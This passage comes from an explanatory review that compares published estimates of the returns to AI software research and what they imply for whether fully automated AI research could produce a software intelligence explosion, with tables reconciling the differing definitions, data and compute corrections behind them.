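| k, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Completion times of METR's tasks |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | *GATE* |

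The calculation starts with the time horizon, which grows by 1.93 log points a year. Part of that growth comes from larger training runs, which would not continue in a software intelligence explosion, so Tadepalli keeps only software's share, about 0.89 log points a year.

Tadepalli then converts longer horizons into a larger share of tasks automated. He assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that the hours of work in long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. The share of working hours in tasks longer than T is therefore proportional to T^(−k). With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The share of work that only people can do then shrinks by about 1.16 log points a year.

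Dividing by 1 − σ gives the ceiling's growth rate, about 3 log points a year. Dividing that by 0.86 gives Tadepalli's 3.45, apart from rounding. Each doubling of cumulative research would cut the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raise the ceiling about 11-fold.

The least certain input is k. The fit uses only the 15 tasks longer than four hours, out of 96 with measured human completion times. Including all 27 tasks longer than an hour gives a k of 0.52, which would lower the capability return to about 1.4. None of the measured tasks took longer than 18.5 hours. METR's suite has 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. The formula therefore extrapolates from tasks that take a day or two to projects that take weeks or months.

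It also assumes that the mix of task lengths in a test suite resembles the mix in AI research. METR chose tasks with automatic scoring and a clear scope, and real research often has neither. Anthropic has better data. It has sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. It has published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the category-level data.

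There is no estimate of σ for AI research either. *GATE*'s value draws on studies of how machines replace workers across the economy. Whitfill and Wu studied AI companies, but they estimated a different substitution, between researchers and the compute used for training and experiments. This gap matters less because the capability return is still about 1.35 with σ at 0 and the other inputs at their baselines. It also stays above 1, at about 2.3, with METR's slower trend since 2019. It falls below 1 only when several inputs are unfavourable together.

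### What the 49% means

Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from distributions covering their ranges.

| | Median | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median capability return is well below the baseline of 3.45 because the baselines for k and σ are towards the top of their ranges. The middle of the distribution is about 1 for k and 0.4 for σ, and with these values the formula gives roughly 2. The lower figure is the better estimate for a reader who trusts the ranges more than the baselines.

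Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the capability return exceeds 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He warns that it "is not the probability" of a software intelligence explosion, and he considers the data too noisy and too dependent on past conditions to support a precise probability. The figure is close to one half mainly because the efficiency return is centred almost exactly on 1. A modest change in the weights on the four efficiency measurements would change the figure considerably.

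Tadepalli puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower return in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw produces an explosion, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do.

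He concludes that a government that wants to prevent an explosion could focus on efficiency. Lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough at his central estimate, but the reduction would have to be about 60% at the top of his interval.

Tadepalli calls the paper a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, and it leaves out experimental compute except in one number. The top of his range for growth in research input, 1.15, is the rate that Ho and Whitfill calculated for OpenAI's staff and compute combined. With that rate the efficiency return is 0.80, and the Cobb-Douglas conversion with a compute share of two thirds lowers it to about 0.27. If that conversion is even roughly right, accounting for experimental compute changes the estimate more than anything the simulation varies.

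Two other omissions could make an explosion more likely than the model implies. In the model, some tasks always remain for people, so AI never takes over all of the research. If AI became better than the best human researchers at choosing what to work on, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on that task. The AI Futures Model, by contrast, treats better research taste as the main driver.

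### From r to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues kept the single r and estimated that progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its estimate may reach more policymakers than any other figure based on r.

They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The ratio λ/β, or r, is 1.39, and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software therefore takes 76% as long as the one before (2^(−0.39)). A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes 8.5 doublings (log₂(10) / 0.39).

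For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. They round 8.5 up to 9 doublings and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The arithmetic is correct, but the speed depends on λ and β separately. Ho and Whitfill themselves called a λ above 1 unrealistic. The next table varies λ and adjusts β to keep r at 1.39, with the first doubling fixed at 4.5 months.

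| λ | Where the value comes from | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Chan and colleagues' average | 17 months |
| 1 | No loss from working in parallel | 23 months |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden's median | 37 months |
| 0.4 | Stockfish | 54 months |

The 4.5-month doubling is also faster than the pace assumed in the r for language models, which is a threefold gain in training efficiency each year, or a doubling every 7.6 months. Using 7.6 months for the first doubling would stretch the 17 months to about 29. But the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI takes over the research. That jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day and that a researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000. This gives a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers,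 which they consider accurate to within a factor of ten either way.

### The same calculation with compute held fixed

Chan and colleagues say they mean labour-only r, but they use Ho and Whitfill's all-input figures, before any correction for compute.

With the correction, progress slows down instead of accelerating. If compute's share is two thirds, λ falls from 1.40 to about 0.47 while β stays at 1.01. Labour-only r is then 0.46, and λ − β is −0.54. Each doubling takes about 46% longer than the last, so the first three take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months. Nine doublings take about 23 years instead of 17 months, and by the end progress is about 30 times slower than at the start. Progress would accelerate only if compute's share of research were below 28%, less than half the share suggested by OpenAI's budget.

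Even then, if automation initially made software research eight times as fast (the median in Davidson and Houlden's model), the nine doublings would take only about three years.

Chan and colleagues leave compute out of the calculation and discuss it as a separate obstacle. They call the evidence on it mixed, mainly because it is an open question whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small runs, more research could improve these methods, and some ideas need little compute or no experiments.

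These are fair reasons to doubt that a cut to one third is exactly right, but weaker reasons for making no cut at all in the headline calculation. Making no cut assumes the most favourable answer to a question the paper calls open. Chan and colleagues state the condition that no other bottlenecks emerge, but 17 months is best read as the result if compute turns out not to matter.

### How long each round takes

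The equation also leaves out the time needed to train a new model, an obstacle that Eth and Davidson had already raised. In the 17-month series, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about 15 days, whereas leading training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving one model through post-training, but they don't know how much improvement this would yield.

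In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that if it has a fixed minimum, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the improvement in each round. Growth could still be faster than exponential, for example if the rate of improvement were proportional to A · log(A). In the usual form of Jones's law, by contrast, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. With Chan and colleagues' parameters, it would do so after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up.

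Ord also objects to the name, because if A stands for efficiency, the model describes ever more workers of the same ability, which he calls a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence. Tadepalli makes a similar complaint, but Tadepalli's remedy adds a second condition, which can make an explosion harder to achieve.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. It equals 1 when λ/β does, but the two usually differ otherwise. For Stockfish, Ord's r would be 0.92, while λ/β is 0.83. For Chan and colleagues' parameters, both come to 1.39, but only because β is almost exactly 1.

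### Is the loop already strong enough?

A value of r describes what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the partly automated loop that exists today could sustain an acceleration without more staff or compute. They describe the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Three of them have to multiply to more than 1:

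return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to training efficiency > 1

The return to research is the same quantity as r for training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues count human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as effort, each weighted by its share of spending, so the result is an all-input r. The estimates that assume full automation with proportional growth in researchers in effect set the product of the other two elasticities to 1.

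The response of capability to training efficiency is the easier of those two to measure. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that a gain in training efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in training compute would. Under that assumption, past results imply that the score rises about 6.5 points per log point of training efficiency, or 4.5 points for each doubling. The assumption could fail if software improvements work better at larger scales.

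How strongly research effort responds to capability is much harder to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the response would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. They find that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop is currently too weak but seems to be getting stronger, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues cite this result when they say that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

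The 15% threshold depends on r. At 6.5 points per log point, it corresponds to an r of about 1. If r were about 1.7, the observed 9% would already be enough. Ho and Whitfill's two values for language models, 1.89 from papers and 0.96 from OpenAI's records, fall on either side of 1.7. Whether the present loop counts as self-sustaining therefore depends on the choice of research input, which also divided the 2025 estimates.

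The 9% figure is no more certain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a gain of about 4 times in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues find such numbers hard to interpret, apart from their upward trend. They also note that the productivity gain from using AI differs from the research effort added by one more point of capability. Two of the nine, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a note published by METR (2026).

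They also offer a second way to estimate the missing elasticity. If AI researchers are worth C^γ · K, where C is capability and K is the compute that runs them, the elasticity equals γ multiplied by that compute's share of research spending. Older work on trading training compute against inference compute implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 in the units of the index. For the elasticity to reach 0.15, companies would need to spend half of their research budgets on running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and the entire budget if γ is 0.15. By the same formula, the 9% would imply that they already spend 30% to 60% of their budgets this way. That looks high given how much they spend on experiments and salaries, so either the reported productivity gains are too high or the estimate of γ is too low.

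### Spurts and wider loops

An acceleration might also stop soon after it begins. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can easily check results, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. If two necessary processes each used half of a system's compute, and AI eliminated the compute used by one but left the other unchanged, overall efficiency would only double. Some components also have little room to improve, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. Progress would then speed up temporarily, without a lasting change in r.

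AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving much at other work. Gains in training efficiency would then accelerate with little effect on the economy. This could happen even if r is high, because the feedback loop depends only on abilities that are useful for AI research.

Income from AI can strengthen the loop by paying for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic feedback together with the way research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. Growth becomes explosive in the model if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard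 to automate do not change this result if automation spreads quickly enough.

Davidson and colleagues contribute this condition rather than a new measurement of r for software. Tadepalli points out that their growth rate for software researchers, 110% a year, was calibrated rather than observed. The six-year figure also does not bear directly on labour-only r, because the economic loop lets compute grow.

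### What the laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could release without much difficulty. The training compute of models since 2024 would show how fast training efficiency is growing. Staff numbers split by seniority and role would separate researchers from other employees. Companies could also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. No public data exist on the last of these. Total research spending would also help if each company supplied its own price index, since compute gets cheaper while salaries do not.

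To estimate the trade-off between researchers and experiments, they would prefer randomised trials like those Ho and Whitfill proposed. Because these are expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The answers would be opinions, but they would bear directly on labour-only r. If a manager expected 20% more progress from doubling the researchers and 60% more from doubling both inputs, then under the Cobb-Douglas form λ would be log₂(1.6), or 0.68, and labour's share would be ln 1.2 / ln 1.6, or 0.39. An all-input r would then have to exceed about 2.6 for software alone to accelerate.

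## Why the published values differ

The central values published since 2020 run from 0.25 to about 6.7. The table lists them by year. "Runtime" covers inference efficiency and its equivalents in chess programs and solvers, and "compute" means experimental compute. "Chosen" marks a range that forecasters set by judgement, and "implied" marks a value worked out from other numbers they published.

| Estimate | r | Interval | Efficiency measure | Research input | Compute | Relative to 1 |
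|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, 2020: US economy | 0.32 | none | productivity | research spending | counted | below |
| Davidson, 2021: machine learning | about 6.7 | none | benchmark scores | authors | not measured | above |
| Davidson, 2023: AI software | 1.25 | 0.8 to 5 (chosen) | training | vision authors | not measured | above |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024: US economy | 0.25 | none reliable | productivity | research spending | counted | below |
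| Erdil and colleagues, 2024: chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) | runtime | tests | counted | below |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024: vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) | training | authors | not measured | above |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024: reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) | sample | authors | not measured | above |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024: SAT solving | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) | runtime | authors | not measured | above, whole interval |
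| Erdil and colleagues, 2024: linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) | runtime | authors | not measured | above |
| Greenblatt, 2025, corrected: language models | 0.9 | none | training | labour and compute | held fixed | below |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025: algorithms in general | about 4 | none | runtime | programmers, graduates | not measured | above |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025: AI software | none | 0.5 to 2 (chosen) | training, adjusted | mainly authors | held fixed | spans 1 |
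| *GATE*, 2025 | 1.25 | none | mixed | mixed | mixed | above |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 2.1 to 2.5 (implied) | none | milestones | human research time | held fixed | above |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (chosen) | training, adjusted | vision authors | held fixed | above |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025: language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | training | papers | not measured | above, whole interval |
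| Ho and Whitfill, 2025: vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | training | papers | not measured | above |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025: reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) | sample | papers | not measured | above |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025: OpenAI | 0.96 | none | training | staff and compute | counted | below |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | 0.79 (implied) | none | training | research taste | held fixed | below |
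| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | 1.39 | none | mixed | papers | not measured | above |
| Tadepalli, 2026: efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) | mainly runtime | staff | not measured | above |

Of the 21 central values, 15 are above 1, but only 2 of the 12 intervals exclude 1, and both lie above it. One is for SAT solving, where the estimate depends on a hardware speed-up that is probably too large. The other is Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models, which extends below 1 when they divide it by three to hold compute fixed.

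The 21 rows are not independent measurements, so the majority of 15 is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. At least eight rows use results from image classification, and most of those use the same nine-month doubling time. Four use a threefold annual gain in the training efficiency of language models. Davidson wrote or co-wrote the sources for six rows, including the one by Chan and colleagues.

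All 12 rows that leave compute unmeasured have a central value above 1, and all 4 that count it have one below 1. This does not prove that compute causes the difference, since two of those four rows describe the US economy and one describes chess. Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures allow a cleaner test, because the definition can change while the data stay the same.

### Three definitions applied to OpenAI

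| Definition | Calculation | r | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.29 | How often did efficiency double for each doubling of staff, while compute also grew? |
| All-input r | 1.1 / 1.15 | 0.96 | How often would it double if cumulative labour and compute both doubled? |
| Labour-only r | 0.96 / 3 | 0.32 | How often would it double if labour grew and compute did not? |

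The choice of definition alone changes r by a factor of four, which is enough to move it across the threshold. Only the last row concerns a software intelligence explosion, and its value still depends on the Cobb-Douglas conversion.

Several of the best-known estimates agree only because their definitions differ. Tadepalli compares his 1.07 with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 and the 0.83 for chess, but 1.07 is a staff-only figure, 1.2 is a labour-only r, and 0.83 is close to an all-input r. Using OpenAI's figures to convert Tadepalli's value to a labour-only r lowers it to about 0.27, less than a quarter of Davidson and Houlden's 1.2.

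The type of efficiency explains less of the spread. The runtime estimates in the table run from 0.83 to about 4, a range that includes most of the training estimates. Tadepalli also finds that the cost of running language models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, has fallen about as fast as the compute needed to train them. With the same staff in the denominator, the two trends give similar values of r. This evidence is limited because the runtime trend covers less than two years.

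### How fast is software improving?

The next table holds research input growth at 0.86 log points a year, Tadepalli's figure for staff at leading AI companies, and varies only the efficiency trend. The last column applies the same division to both ends of each trend's interval.

| What researchers measured | Growth, log points per year | r | Range of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained language models, gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | none |
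| Retrained language models, all gains | 0.80 | 0.93 | none |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.39 to 2.4 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.68 to 2.1 |
| Price of running language models, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1.36 | 0.50 to 2.2 |
| Training compute for a given score on a combined index | 1.85 | 2.15 | 0.81 to 4.5 |

The trends give values from 0.10 to 2.15, and every range in the last column includes 1. The intervals are 95%, except the one around the price trend, which is 90%.

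**Language-model training.** In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Tadepalli reports their estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

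The method assumes that software improves exponentially and that all developers have equally good software at any date. With updated data, Epoch AI gives a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. That would put r between 0.47 and 4.8, so this source is compatible with nearly every estimate in the opening table.

**Retrained designs.** *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports the transformer experiments that Ho cites as a reason to doubt high values of r. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

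A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is 0.09 log points a year, compared with 0.80 a year for the whole gain. The higher rate is too high for an explosion on fixed hardware, because it includes savings that appeared as companies trained ever larger models, and those savings would stop growing. But the lower rate is too low, because it excludes the very large saving that a developer already working at the largest scale would have received from inventing the transformer, even with no further growth in compute.

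The true rate for fixed hardware should therefore lie between 0.09 and 0.80, if the extrapolation is sound and future innovations resemble past ones. With staff growth of 0.86, that range puts r below 1 even before any correction for experimental compute, though the study leaves out gains from post-training.

Among studies of running costs, Tadepalli gives the most weight to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Cheaper hardware explained about 1.3-fold of the yearly fall in price, leaving a 3.22-fold annual gain, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

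Unadjusted prices have fallen much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score. Tadepalli explains why it would be a mistake to divide those rates by 0.86, which would give an r of 2.6 to 7.9. Prices also reflect hardware and commercial decisions, and developers can use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run, for instance by training a small model for longer than usual. Reducing the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which a developer with fixed hardware would have to take from other uses.

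**The combined index.** *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Its main method gives a sixfold gain in training efficiency each year, and Chan and colleagues cite the paper for a doubling time of 4.5 months. Two other methods in the paper give 10-fold and 20-fold gains, which would raise r to 2.7 and 3.5.

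Part of the gap between 0.99 and 1.85 probably comes from post-training. The combined index captures some of its benefits, while the 2024 study deliberately excluded them. The 2024 study's data also end in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and progress may have sped up since then.

The direct way to measure the trend in software efficiency is to find models with similar scores and see how the training compute they needed fell over time. Epoch AI shows that this method can give badly wrong estimates when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this difference between two companies' software as a monthly trend would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

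Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, produces a much bigger gain in measured training efficiency than in inference efficiency. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed about 3% of its training compute. Counted as software progress, that is a gain of more than 30-fold, but total compute went up because BERT had to be trained first. DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters than BERT, so running it should take about 40% less compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold.

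A simpler comparison in Epoch AI's essay avoids some of these problems. The open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although both took the same compute to train. The essay's estimate from this comparison is an annual gain of 2-fold to 5-fold, which would give an r of 0.8 to 1.9.

Tadepalli's value of 1.07 is a weighted average of four of these trends, with half the weight on prices. With equal weights, r would be 0.92. If he dropped the 0.09 trend and kept the other weights in proportion, r would be 1.26. All of these choices are defensible, so his central estimate gives almost no information about which side of the threshold r is on.

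### Who counts as a researcher

Greenblatt estimated that research labour at AI companies grew 1.6-fold a year, or 0.47 log points. Replacing 0.86 with 0.47 raises Tadepalli's value from 1.07 to 1.96. The combined index would give 3.9, and every trend in the table except the lowest would give at least 1.7.

Most of that rise comes from Greenblatt's discount for researchers working in parallel. Without it, input growth is 0.69 and r is 1.33. A growing workforce of AI researchers would presumably lose some efficiency to parallel work too. If the same discount applies to them, it cancels out and 1.33 is the right comparison.

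Including compute in the input, by contrast, lowers r. With Ho and Whitfill's combined growth rate of 1.15, r falls to 0.80 for image classifiers and 1.61 for the combined index. Dividing by three to account for fixed compute leaves r below 1 for every trend in the table, with a maximum of 0.54.

In computer vision, the choice of how to measure research input affects the estimate more than it does for the companies. With the nine-month doubling time, the estimate is 4.6 using Davidson's salary-weighted authors, 1.44 using authors who publish on both vision and deep learning, and 1.26 using papers. Descriptions of the inputs can also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues write that Ho and Whitfill counted unique authors, but Ho and Whitfill write that they counted papers.

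In Tadepalli's simulation, the efficiency trend accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and growth in research input accounts for 11%. He measures uncertainty as the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the share of simulated draws that end in an explosion. At his p of 0.49, the variance is 0.25, and learning the true efficiency trend would reduce it to about 0.14 on average. All the inputs other than the efficiency trend, including research input, together account for 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% comes from interactions, since a given efficiency trend may be fast enough for an explosion if research input grew slowly but not if it grew quickly.

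These percentages depend on the ranges he chose. The top of his range for efficiency growth is almost five times the bottom, but for research input it is only 1.8 times. He set the lower end of the input range by symmetry rather than from data, as far below his central value as the upper end is above it on a logarithmic scale.

If the range for input growth extended down to 23% a year, the growth rate of research and engineering staff across the whole sector, input growth would account for about 60% of the variance in the log of the efficiency return, up from about 15% now. Better efficiency data would still help a great deal, but the choice of which researchers to count could matter more.

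### Adjustments for smarter AI and post-training

The remaining differences come from how the estimates treat gains that no efficiency trend measures well. Davidson's adjustments for more capable models and for post-training together raise his estimate 2.9-fold. Eth and Davidson's adjustments for the same two gains could raise their estimate up to 4-fold. Ho and Whitfill make neither adjustment.

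Removing Davidson's two upward adjustments lowers his final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.41, close to Ho and Whitfill's 0.42 for vision with compute held fixed. The match is partly luck, because Ho and Whitfill reduce r only for compute, whereas Davidson also reduces it for the fixed scale of hardware and for worsening returns. But the total downward corrections are about the same size, so nearly all of the disagreement about vision comes from Davidson's upward adjustments.

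The same adjustments would raise the OpenAI value from 0.32 to 0.93, or to about 1.3 with Eth and Davidson's full factors. A forecaster who accepts Ho and Whitfill's data and compute correction could therefore still expect software progress to accelerate.

The post-training factor is hard to estimate. Epoch AI lists three rough figures: Anthropic's informal estimate of 3-fold a year, a gain of 5-fold to 30-fold from individual techniques, and a gain of about 10-fold from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Only the first is an annual rate, and Anthropic gave no reasoning for it.

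Some trends already include post-training gains, so it is easy to count those gains twice. A threefold gain from pretraining multiplied by a threefold gain from post-training is ninefold, which is close to Ho's later estimate of 10-fold for all training. Compared with pretraining alone, the ninefold gain doubles r, as does Eth and Davidson's largest post-training factor. Applying that factor to Ho's 10-fold trend would therefore count the post-training gains twice. The price trend has a similar problem because its prices are for finished models.

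The adjustment for smarter AI has even less evidence behind it, because researchers have not agreed how to convert greater ability into a number of extra workers. Chan and colleagues call it "frustratingly" unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh capability against efficiency. Tadepalli avoids the conversion by giving capability its own return, so it would be wrong to multiply his 1.07 by Davidson's factor of 2. Capability gains can only raise r in Davidson's approach, while Tadepalli treats them as a separate requirement that progress could fail to meet.

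### Which estimates contradict each other

Some of the largest gaps are between estimates of different things. Davidson's estimates of 6.7 in 2021 and 1.25 in 2023 use different units of progress. The values for chess and vision could both be correct, because r can differ between fields. The estimates for the US economy and OpenAI are both 0.32, but the first describes how national productivity responds to all research spending, while the second describes how training efficiency would respond to labour alone.

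Other estimates address the same question and are compatible. The two main values for vision are 1.44 and 1.26, and each is well inside the other's interval.

Ho and Whitfill's two values for language models, 1.89 and 0.96, do conflict. Both are treated as an all-input r, but the paper count behind 1.89 implies about half as much growth in research input as the OpenAI records behind 0.96. The paper count can be accurate for papers and the records for one company, but they cannot both represent the research that produced the same progress. The lower value is also outside the interval around the higher one.

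The values implied by *AI 2027* (2.1 or more) and the AI Futures Model (0.79) also conflict. Here the same group changed its mind, so the two values are not rival opinions held at the same time.

Greenblatt's corrected 0.9 and Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 are both estimates of labour-only r for language models, and they differ mainly in the compute share. Greenblatt's figures give 0.38 if the share is 0.67 instead of 0.4. An experiment measuring how much researchers slow down with less compute could therefore resolve most of this conflict, without better data on efficiency.

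Davidson and Houlden's estimates of r are hard to reconcile with Ho and Whitfill's. Davidson and Houlden's simulations never draw an r below 0.4, so they give no probability to a value as low as 0.32. The two pairs define software progress differently, but both use r to predict whether AI research would accelerate on fixed hardware, and their central values lead to opposite predictions. To choose between them, a forecaster would mainly need to know how much more research a better model does than a larger number of copies of the old one.
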